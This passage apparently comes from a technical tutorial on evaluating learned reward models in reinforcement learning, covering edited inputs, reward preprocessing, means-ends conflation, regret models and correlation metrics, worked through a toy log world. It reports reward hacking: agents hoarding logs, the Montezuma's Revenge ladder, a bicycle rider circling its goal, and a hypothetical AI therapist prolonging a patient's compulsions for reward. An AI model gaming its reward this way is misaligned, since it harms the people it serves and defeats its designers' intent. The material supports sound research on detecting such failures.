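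They tested the guess by changing the number of goals, much as a resource comparison changes the number of logs:

| Hand-made input | True reward | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

The guess was right. The model was wrong on all three inputs, although it had closely matched the true reward on the original task. The saliency maps indicated where to look but would not have confirmed the guess on their own. The hand-made inputs showed what the model did there.

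The next test used a new world, TwoGoals, with a goal in both corners. Like the true reward, the model scored reaching a goal higher than not reaching one, but its values were about 0 and slightly less than 0 instead of 1 and 0. Policies trained on the model still had almost the same true returns as policies trained on the true reward.

Michaud and colleagues point out that this was luck. If the world also contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the model would head for that object and earn a true return of 0.

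They also studied two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, by blurring one patch of the screen at a time and recording how much the model's score changed. In Breakout the model depended mostly on the position of the ball, which makes sense in a game about hitting bricks with a ball. In Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the display in the same step that the player earns a point, so the model could detect the reward from the change in digits alone. Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the model to use. The researchers recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games.

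They then removed it themselves, without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's scores stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The returns of policies trained in each version did not follow that pattern:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, display shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, display removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
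| Seaquest, display shown | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, display removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The shares in the last column come from division. The Seaquest model lost the feature it relied on most, and its policy came closer to the one trained on the true reward. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this, but the figures provide no evidence that the noisier reward did more damage.

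Testing with hand-made inputs can show that a reward model computes the wrong thing, but not whether the error will change the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the methods counting every change in score equally. Rescaling the rewards changes every score without changing behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states barely changes the scores but can send the agent to the wrong state. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods may miss problems altogether, so finding no problems could give false confidence.

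### Simplifying a reward before reading it

One response is to remove the harmless variation first. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) treats a reward as one member of a family of equivalent rewards and looks for the one that is easiest to read. The method keeps the scale fixed and searches for the potential shaping that minimises a cost function, which measures how hard the reward is to read. The sparse version averages the absolute size of the rewards, or the logarithm of 1 plus that size, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. The smooth version averages the change from each reward to the next, which favours slow trends over time. The method only needs to query the reward model, so it works however the model was built or trained.

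In the log world, adding a potential of −3 per log turns P(3) back into the true reward, 10 for cooking and 0 for everything else. Whether the search stops there depends on the cost. The absolute rewards over the eight possible steps add up to 10 in this version, but only 3.4 in an equivalent version that gives −0.73, −0.81, −0.9 and −1 for waiting with 0, 1, 2 and 3 logs and 0 for gathering and cooking. A designer who saw that second version might well not realize that the goal is to cook a meal. The logarithmic cost is slightly lower for the original, at 2.40 against 2.48.

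The most revealing version of H(0.2) is one in which waiting always scores 0. A potential of 2 per log produces this version, which gives 1.8 for each log gathered and 4.6 for the meal. It has the same best policy as H(0.2) in any world with the same discount, and it is far easier to judge because its rewards can be compared directly with the designer's intended rewards of 0 for logs and 10 for a meal. For H(c) in general, the rewards are 9c for each log gathered and 10 − 27c for the meal. The reward for cooking becomes negative when c exceeds 10/27, which is exactly where the agent stops cooking.

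Neither sparse cost would have produced this version. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single cost captures readability, and suggest using several and letting the user choose among the results.

They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. When they disguised a simple hand-written reward with shaping, even random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on learned rewards. A model fitted to synthetic preferences still looked very noisy afterwards, although the goal was somewhat easier to see, and a model fitted to demonstrations was even further from the true reward.

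On mountain car, a standard control task, the simplified versions of the learned rewards were much easier to read than the originals but still contained some noise. The method had removed shaping cleanly from hand-written rewards in the same task, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned models. The method is most useful to a tester for showing which parts of a learned reward need an explanation other than shaping, though it can't certify a model.

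Two equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. A training algorithm may find the best policy under one and miss it under the other, so a simplified version of a reward doesn't always predict what an agent trained on the original will do.

### Edited scenes for robot reward models

More recent studies apply edited inputs to large reward models for robots, which score a video of the robot against a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Given a video of a success and one of a failure, Robometer, one of these reward models, scored the success higher 85% of the time overall. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

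Their edit works like a resource comparison. After each attempt in the simulator, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new version with Robometer. Opening a drawer the instruction didn't name should earn no reward, so closing it should not change the score.

| Type of attempt | Original score | Score after the edit |
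|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Opened the wrong drawer | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| All attempts | 0.32 | 0.27 |

When the robot opened the wrong drawer, most of the score Robometer gave it came from that drawer. Robometer also still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer when the instruction was changed to name the upper one.

Luo and colleagues also addressed the problem that had stopped Michaud and colleagues, predicting behaviour from scores. They considered training that rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the initial policy. Carried out perfectly, such training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by an exponential of its score, then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. If the training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer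 scored 0.61 against an average of 0.32, so training should make it more common. After the edit, it scored 0.19 against an average of 0.27, so training should no longer have that effect.

Training with the original scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% of attempts to 25%, and raised successes by about 10 percentage points. With the edited scores, failures rose only to 16%, about the same as when training with the simulator's own record of success, and successes rose by 14 points. The rule predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

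They also ran a control that every test of this kind should include. Rendering an image again can change it slightly, and these changes alone might affect the score. So they rendered the final scene a second time without moving anything and trained on those scores. The wrong-object failures increased as before, which means that the different result had come from putting the objects back, not from rendering the image again.

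This is much stronger evidence than a slope on its own, but it comes from only two simulated tasks, plus a check of the drawer policies on a physical robot. The edit also requires a simulator that can put objects back. With real footage, a tester would have to alter the images some other way, which might itself affect the score.

Other studies change only the camera. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared rewards for the same robot behaviour from different viewpoints. In one example, zooming the camera changed the mean reward by 314% for a model called VIPER, 42% for ReWiND and 1.4% for DiTaR, the paper's own method. The true reward would not change, since the robot did the same thing each time. The percentages may overstate the harm, because if a zoom lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking of equally long videos would stay the same.

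A change of camera should sometimes change the score. In a test from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A camera at the front shows every step, but the camera on the robot's wrist faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the bottle opener going in. Most of the models gave credit from the front view and withheld it when they had only the wrist view. The true reward is the same in both cases, but the wrist view alone doesn't show enough to justify full credit. For models that work from images, the prediction in the first step of the procedure must therefore account for what each image shows.

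## When a reward model mistakes means for ends

People usually want logs for the sake of the meal, so a reward model that assigns reward to the logs themselves has mistaken a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues analyzed how a standard fitting method produces this error and how much harm it can cause.

### How value gets into a fitted reward

The usual formula for fitting a reward model assumes that people compare clips by the total reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car scrapes the wall and escapes. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total reward, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the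 second.

Marklund and colleagues describe such choices with the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of a clip's last state to the rewards earned before it:

bootstrapped return = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₜ₋₁) + V(sₜ)

The person chooses between two clips by the same exponential formula as before, but applied to these totals.

Suppose a developer fits a reward r̂ ("r-hat") to these choices and assumes that only rewards matter. The simplest clips are single transitions from the same state s to two possible next states, x and y. The person's totals are r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y), so the choice depends on V(x) − V(y). The fitted model's totals are r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y), so its prediction depends on r̂(x) − r̂(y). With unlimited data, the best fit makes these two differences equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain of other states, then r̂ equals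 V plus a constant, so the developer has learned a value function instead of a reward.

In the log world, an agent with two logs can wait or gather. Both steps have a true reward of 0, but gathering leads to a state with a value of 10 and waiting leads to one with a value of 9. After discounting, the totals are 9 and 8.1, so the person gathers 71% of the time. To match this, a model that scores only the number of logs must score three logs 0.9 higher than two. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the second log and 0.73 for the first. All three values are far above the 0.37 per log at which the holding reward H(c) stops producing meals.

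Longer clips contain more real reward, so the fitted model becomes a mixture of reward and value.

### A small amount of conflation in three states

Marklund and colleagues call this mixing conflation. A fitted reward r̂ conflates r and V if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β (beta) above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the fitted reward is pure value. The numbers c and k allow for differences in scale and zero point, which don't change the ranking of policies in the tasks they study. These tasks never end, and a policy's score is its average reward per step. "Value" therefore has a slightly different meaning here. It is the expected total, from a state onward, of each step's reward minus the best achievable average.

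Their example has three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε (epsilon) at each step.
- **The intermediate state** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- **The goal** has a reward of M. From there the agent returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns a reward of 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.971 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, from staying in the intermediate state forever.

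Suppose a reward model gives the correct reward for the common state and the goal but gives 5 for the intermediate state. The table compares this model with the true reward and with pure value, shifted so that the common state scores 0.

| Scores used as reward | Common | Intermediate | Goal | Average if the agent keeps moving | Average if it stays at the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
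| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.971 | −1 |
| Model with the error | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Pure value | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |

An agent trained on the model with the error stays in the intermediate state, where the average true reward is −1. The model still scores the goal 20 times as high as the intermediate state, but the agent can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps.

By the definition above, the model's degree of conflation is only about 6%, but even a degree of just over 2% is enough to change the agent's behavior. At that point the intermediate state's reward is more than 0.99, and the agent prefers to stay there. Such a small degree is enough because the intermediate state is one step from the goal, which makes its value nearly as high as the goal's.

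Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the fitted reward is pure value, neither M nor ε has to be extreme. At ε = 0.01, the worst outcome follows whenever M is above about 1.01, and M must already be above 1 for the goal to be worth pursuing.

The slightly better results with learned rewards in the robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues suggest that rewarding useful steps can help an agent learn. Potential shaping does this safely because it subtracts the reward for progress when the agent loses ground. A reward that conflates means with ends gives reward again at every useful step and never subtracts it. Marklund and colleagues cite a simulated bicycle whose rider, a learning agent, earned reward for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle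 the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

### When conflation does serious harm

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

In the log world, the agent can cook only once, because cooking ends the episode, but it can hold three logs forever. The more patient the agent is, the less reward per log it takes to make holding them better than cooking. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers that threshold from 0.37 per log to 0.034, about a third of one percent of the meal's reward. A tester who measures a small slope therefore can't call it harmless without knowing how long the agent could collect the extra reward.

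The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer as treatment progresses. A reward model fitted to choices between therapists' transcripts could reward each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a system trained on that model might earn the most reward by prompting short successes forever.

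The theorem about small degrees of conflation covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to heavily influence real models.

### Choices that reflect regret

Another account of how people choose leads to a much milder result. In the model proposed by Knox and colleagues, people compare clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available. For a single action, the shortfall is the difference between the value of the state and the value of taking that action. The same difference with its sign reversed is called the advantage, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. In a deterministic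 world without discounting, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)).

The part in brackets is the bootstrapped return, so the two accounts differ only in whether people allow for how good the starting position was. A person might compare a clip of the agent cooking with three logs and a clip of it gathering its first log. The discounted bootstrapped returns are 10 and 7.29, so a person judging by them should choose cooking 94% of the time. Both clips show the best action available, so their regret is 0, and a person judging by regret should choose each half the time.

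Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips in a grid world. Regret predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did, and reward models fitted with regret led to policies that matched people's preferences better. This is good evidence against the usual assumption that preferences follow the sum of rewards. But because regret was compared with the sum of rewards, the result doesn't show that people use regret rather than bootstrapped return. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in fields where they have little expertise.

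*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people choose by regret but the developer fits the model as if only rewards mattered, the fitted scores approximate the advantage. In the log world, the exact advantages are 0 for gathering and cooking, and −0.73, −0.81, −0.9 and −1 for waiting with 0, 1, 2 and 3 logs. These are the scores of the hard-to-read equivalent reward from the last section, which is the true reward shaped using each state's value as its potential.

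Exact advantages are harmless because the highest reward available in every state is 0. No policy can have a return above 0, and an agent gets 0 only by always taking actions that are best under the true reward. This holds for any discount used in training, so the small change of discount that made P(40) fail does not affect the agent.

### Why approximate advantages can fail

A fitted model only approximates the advantages. It may also add a constant to the reward for every step, because clips of equal length don't determine that constant. This can do harm here too. If the constant is 1.2, cooking with three logs earns 1.2 and waiting forever earns a total of 2. The model still ranks cooking above waiting, but an agent trained on it never cooks.

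More generally, the danger comes from loops, which are sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, a loop with a positive total reward lets the agent collect unlimited reward by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent will finish even when the task is to keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent trained with the learned advantages as its reward to one that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The runs used synthetic preferences that followed the regret model, so they don't test whether people actually choose by regret.

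A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the episode, where every further step has a reward of 0. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the episode often remains. Agents did, however, learn faster from the approximate advantages than from the true reward.

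They also suggest why the same mistake seems to do little harm in language models. Developers commonly treat each reply as a separate task and ignore its effect on later replies. A model trained to give the highest-scoring reply is then taking the action with the highest advantage, which is the right way to use an advantage. The risk of loops would return if developers added up the same scores over a long conversation.

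The form of the reward model also affects whether conflation does harm. In a deterministic world, bootstrapped return and regret predict the same choices between clips with the same start, because the starting value cancels. Exact advantages do no harm, yet Marklund and colleagues find severe harm from such choices because they fit a reward that depends only on the state. Arriving at two logs from one has an advantage of 0, and staying at two logs has an advantage of −0.9. Both steps end with two logs, so a state-only model must give them the same score, which means it cannot represent the advantage and learns the value instead.

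A model that scores transitions can represent the advantage, but comparisons from the same start don't require it to. Scores of 10 for cooking and 9 for waiting with three logs fit those choices just as well as 0 and −1. With the first pair, waiting forever gives a return of 90, and the agent never cooks. Comparisons between clips with different starts could distinguish the two pairs, provided the tester knows whether people allow for one clip starting from a better position.

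### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the game score. Normally, their reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. They also tested the best reward models by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The model's predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell.

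In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They see this as conflation in an environment with both dangerous properties, since the agent can stand on the ladder for any length of time but can't keep returning to the goal.

The behaviour fits their account, but the cause may be different. The frozen models were apparently fitted to the choices of a synthetic oracle that judged each clip by the game score alone, so it gave no credit for what a clip might lead to. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise timing. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and a preference for a clip doesn't show which moment earned the points. A model can therefore reward the steps just before a success even if the person or program making the choices never rewards a means.

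Ibarz and colleagues' results with human labels are better evidence that people's choices cause conflation of means and ends. They told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the annotators still gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the resulting reward, dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because it led to an easy hit after the restart. In games that require exploration, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and this preference trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour.

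Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, annotators could mark down the exploit once it became common. A test of a frozen model is therefore harder to pass, and it is the relevant test if the developer plans to reuse the model without further labels.

### Keys and chests

Policies can make a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each key could open only one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

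The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

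The experiment shows how to expose this error, but it doesn't show that reward models make it, because no reward model was involved. When keys are scarce, valuing them as means and valuing them as ends lead to nearly the same behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the same kind of mazes to compare the true goal with a false goal that also rewards keys. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguished the two goals, because an agent with the false goal collects keys somewhat too early but still opens chests. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests did distinguish them, because the false goal leads to long detours for keys. A tester should therefore look at situations where collecting more of the resource no longer helps.

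Langosco and colleagues also directly examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. They compared the critic's output on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage of a level, but the output was much higher near the end. Removing the coin therefore showed that the critic based its estimates on something else.

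### Removing the use of a resource

If a reward model gives higher scores to states with more logs, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **The designer wants logs.** They may be worth having in themselves, in which case the slope is correct.
- **Shaping.** The slope comes from harmless terms that cancel over a whole trajectory.
- **Conflation.** People chose logs for the meal, and the model credits the logs.
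- **A chance association.** In the training clips, rooms with more logs also happened to be tidier, and people preferred tidy rooms.

A tester can separate them by removing what makes logs useful. For example, if the agent cooks in a fireplace, the tester removes the fireplace from the inputs, changes nothing else and measures the effect of logs again. This removal test is a proposal, not an established method, and the predictions below are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

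Matched paths are better than single steps here because they cancel shaping even if the shaping potential depends on the fireplace. The table gives the return of gather-gather-wait minus that of wait-gather-gather, with both paths starting with no logs. A positive number means the model gives the agent more reward for having logs sooner.

| Explanation | With a fireplace | Without a fireplace |
|---|---|---|
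| The designer wants logs, at 0.2 each per step | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Shaping, P(3) | 0 | 0 |
| Conflation of degree 0.2, where the model has learned that logs need a fireplace | 0.29 | 0 |
| Conflation, where the model scores every log at 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Chance association worth 0.2 per log | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The third row follows from the values of the states. With a fireplace, the values are 7.29, 8.1 and 9 for 0, 1 and 2 logs. Without a fireplace, they are all 0 because no meal is possible.

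If the difference disappears when the fireplace is removed, the reward model has probably mistaken a means for an end. The model is still faulty, because an agent trained with it where there is a fireplace could hoard logs.

If the difference remains, the test has ruled out very little. A model trained only on rooms with fireplaces had no data showing that logs are useless in rooms without them, so it may have conflated means and ends in the cruder way shown in the fourth row. The designer can say whether the first explanation is true. Detecting a chance association requires new clips in which tidiness and the number of logs vary independently, because refitting on the old clips would probably reproduce it.

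The removal test could mislead in two ways. First, the tester might leave the logs with another use. If the agent can also sell them, they keep some of their value without a fireplace, so conflation will still leave a positive difference. Second, the edit itself might distort the scores, because a room with a missing fireplace may look so unusual that the model scores everything about the same. As a control, the tester can remove something irrelevant of similar size, such as a cupboard, and check that the difference stays the same.

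A version of the test modeled on the keys-and-chests mazes avoids strange inputs. The fireplace stays, and the agent can hold up to six logs while a meal still needs only three, so the fourth and fifth logs add nothing to the value of the state. If the agent starts with three logs, gather-gather-wait and wait-gather-gather should have the same return under a model that tracks value, but still differ by 0.34 under one that gives a reward of 0.2 for every log. This version has the same weakness, since a model may have learned that more logs are better without learning where the benefit stops.

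If a reward model mistakes means for ends because of a chance association in the clips, the remedy is more varied clips. But more clips of any kind won't remove the conflation if the fitting formula misdescribes how people choose. For that case, Van Roy (2025) recommends the bootstrapped return in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes. The developer fits a reward function and a value function together, so that the value function, rather than the reward function, can account for what a clip leads to.

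## What a correlation with the true reward shows

In a benchmark world with a hidden score, the simplest way to compare a reward model with the true reward is to correlate the two. IQ-Learn, a 2021 paper on a method for learning from demonstrations, reported a correlation of 0.99 between the method's recovered rewards and the true ones on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the log world, however, a reward model can reach 0.99 and still produce an agent that never cooks a meal.

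### Correlating the rewards of single steps

Pearson correlation measures how closely the true rewards and the model's rewards follow a straight line. The calculation subtracts the average true reward from each step's true reward and divides by the standard deviation of the true rewards. It does the same with the model's rewards, multiplies the two results for each step, and averages the products over all the steps. A result of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

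The average depends on which steps the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. This choice is called the coverage distribution.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the rewards and uses only their order. Kendall's tau-b, a common version, looks at every pair of steps. A pair is concordant if both rewards put the same step higher, and discordant if they disagree. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs, X pairs tied only under the model and Y pairs tied only under the true reward,

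tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The log world has eight possible steps: waiting or gathering with 0, 1 or 2 logs, and waiting or cooking with 3. With equal weights they give these correlations with the true reward:

| Reward model | Pearson | Tau-b | Does its agent cook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus 2 per step | 1 | 1 | No |
| H(0.2) | 0.998 | 0.53 | Yes |
| H(0.5) | 0.991 | 0.53 | No |
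| P(1) | 0.980 | 0.50 | Yes |
| P(3) | 0.056 | 0.07 | Yes |
| P(4) | −0.487 | −0.50 | Yes |

Neither column separates the agents that cook from those that don't. H(0.5) scores well because cooking accounts for 88% of the variance in the true reward, so the correlation mostly reflects whether cooking stands out from the other steps. H(0.5) gives cooking 11.5 and every other step at most 1.5. But the agent can cook only once, and it can collect 1.5 indefinitely by waiting with three logs. Waiting forever is worth 15, so the agent never cooks and its true return is 0.

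The top row is worse because both correlations are exactly 1, even though the constant added in that row makes the agent wait forever. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either correlation.

Harmless shaping has the opposite effect. P(3) spreads credit for the meal over the gathering steps and subtracts it when the agent cooks, so cooking earns a reward of 1 and gathering the first log earns 2.7. This removes most of the step-by-step agreement with the true reward, but the best policy is still the designer's. With P(4), cooking becomes the lowest-scoring step.

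Tau-b can't distinguish H(0.2) from H(0.5) because they put the eight steps in the same order. Its value is only 0.53 for both because the true reward is the same for seven of the steps, while the holding rewards differ across most of them.

If the sample doesn't include cooking, neither correlation is defined, because the true reward is 0 at every step, so its standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This is a problem in tasks where success is rare. If one step in 1,000 earns a reward, a random sample of 200 steps has an 82% chance of containing no rewarded steps.

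### Correlating whole returns

An agent maximises its return, so correlating the returns of whole trajectories is a more natural test. Gleave and colleagues call this episode return correlation and included it as a baseline because other researchers had been comparing rewards by plotting their returns against each other. In the table below, every trajectory starts with no logs and runs until the agent cooks, or forever if it never does.

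| Behaviour | True return | H(0.2) | H(0.5) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather three logs and cook | 7.29 | 8.23 | 9.64 | 7.29 |
| Wait once, then do the same | 6.56 | 7.41 | 8.68 | 6.56 |
| Wait ten times, then do the same | 2.54 | 2.87 | 3.36 | 2.54 |
| Gather three logs and hoard them | 0 | 4.88 | 12.20 | 0 |
| Never gather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation with true return | 1 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1 |

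Correlating returns is much better than correlating single-step rewards. The harmless model gets a perfect correlation, and H(0.5) does badly because it gives the hoarder the highest return.

The improvement depends on all the trajectories starting in the same state. Shaping lowers each complete return by the potential of the trajectory's starting state, which can change the correlation only if the starting states differ.

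Suppose the tester instead records the best possible behaviour from each of the four starting states. The last column reverses the sign of every reward in P(3), so the resulting model penalises meals.

| Logs at the start | True return | P(3) | P(3) with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 | −7.29 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 5.10 | −5.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Pearson correlation with true return | 1 | −0.998 | 0.998 |

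P(3), the model that always produces the right behaviour, has a correlation of −0.998 with the true reward, while the model whose agent never cooks has a correlation of 0.998. Each extra log at the start raises the true return by about 0.9, but P(3) also subtracts 3 for it, so its returns fall as the true returns rise.

Shaping can push the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 if it applies to both rewards, which can happen when the benchmark's own score contains shaping. Adding the same very large potential to two unrelated rewards makes their returns consist almost entirely of the same starting-state term, so the correlation approaches 1. Adding the potential to one reward and subtracting it from the other makes the correlation approach −1. Both results require only that at least two starting states have different potentials. The shaping does not change which policies are best under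 each reward.

Gleave and colleagues found that episode return correlation took little compute and predicted how similar the trained policies would be. But they found it sensitive to the choice of trajectories, and rejected it as a general measure because shaping can change it. A tester can avoid the shaping problem by using a single starting state or by calculating a separate correlation for each starting state.

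### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Return correlation still requires the numerical true reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) replaces it with a person's ranking of trajectories. The paper's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between that ranking and the ranking by return under a reward model. It uses only the pairs the person has compared, so the person's ranking doesn't have to be complete. A coefficient of 1 means that the two rankings order every pair the same way, and −1 means that they order every pair oppositely.

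Their example is a driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

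Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because the person and the reward function both rank a safe trip first, staying parked second and a crash last. The reward function is wrong about how much worse a crash is, which a ranking of single outcomes can't show. Muslimani and colleagues therefore define the coefficient over probability distributions of trajectories and treat a single trajectory as a special case. This matters wherever the world or the policy is random, because choosing a policy then means choosing between gambles.

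In never-ending tasks, shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, a large enough potential on the states that are likelier under one of them will reverse the order of the two sides. Positive rescaling never changes the coefficient, and in never-ending tasks, neither does adding a constant to every reward. In the log world, where episodes can end, adding 2 to the reward at every step reverses the order of the trajectories that differ in true return, so the coefficient is −1, although a single-step correlation gave the same model a perfect score.

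The choice of trajectories matters as much as the formula. Suppose the designer ranks the five behaviours from the last section by their true returns, with hoarding and never gathering tied. The first column of figures below uses the complete trajectories, the second uses the same trajectories but with the hoarder's cut off after ten steps, and the third leaves the hoarder out.

| Reward model | All five complete | Hoarder cut off after ten steps | Hoarder left out |
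|---|---|---|---|
| P(3) | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| H(0.2) | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1 |
| H(0.5) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1 |

With all five trajectories complete, the coefficients are informative. H(0.5) ranks three pairs differently from the designer, because it puts hoarding above every trajectory that ends in a meal. H(0.2) puts hoarding above only one of these, the trajectory in which the agent idles for ten steps.

Without the hoarder, all three models get a perfect coefficient, so the result would not warn a tester about H(0.5). Cutting the recording to ten steps is almost as bad. The hoarder then collects only 6.96 under H(0.5), less than the 9.64 for cooking promptly, and would need 17 steps to collect more. The cut also makes the harmless model, P(3), look worse. Under P(3), the hoarder keeps credit for three logs that would have been subtracted over the rest of the trajectory, so it scores 3.14, more than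 the 2.54 for the agent that idles and then cooks. As a result, P(3) gets the same coefficient as H(0.5) and a lower one than H(0.2).

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the coefficient for a reward function and a discount factor together, so the discount also affects it. In the log world, raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the coefficient of H(0.2) over all five complete trajectories from 0.74 to 0.32. The drop is correct, because an agent trained on H(0.2) at the higher discount would hoard.

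### How researchers use the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants saw pairs of reward functions and tried to choose the one that matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

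Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and the ranked trajectories. Adding the coefficients raised this to 93%, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Participants also reported a lower mental workload.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The "expert" was the task's own score, so its ranking contained no human error. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one reward function averaged about 30 to 52 steps without hunger, while agents trained with the other averaged less than 2. The study therefore doesn't show that the coefficient helps people choose between two reasonably good reward functions. The recordings also stopped after 200 steps, while the proof about shaping assumes they never end. At the discount of 0.99 used to train the agents, about 13% of the final state's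 potential would remain in a return.

The researchers also checked how many trajectories a person has to rank. They calculated the coefficients of 54 reward functions from small samples and compared them with the coefficients from 1,200 trajectories:

| Trajectories in the sample | Average rank correlation with the full set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
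| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
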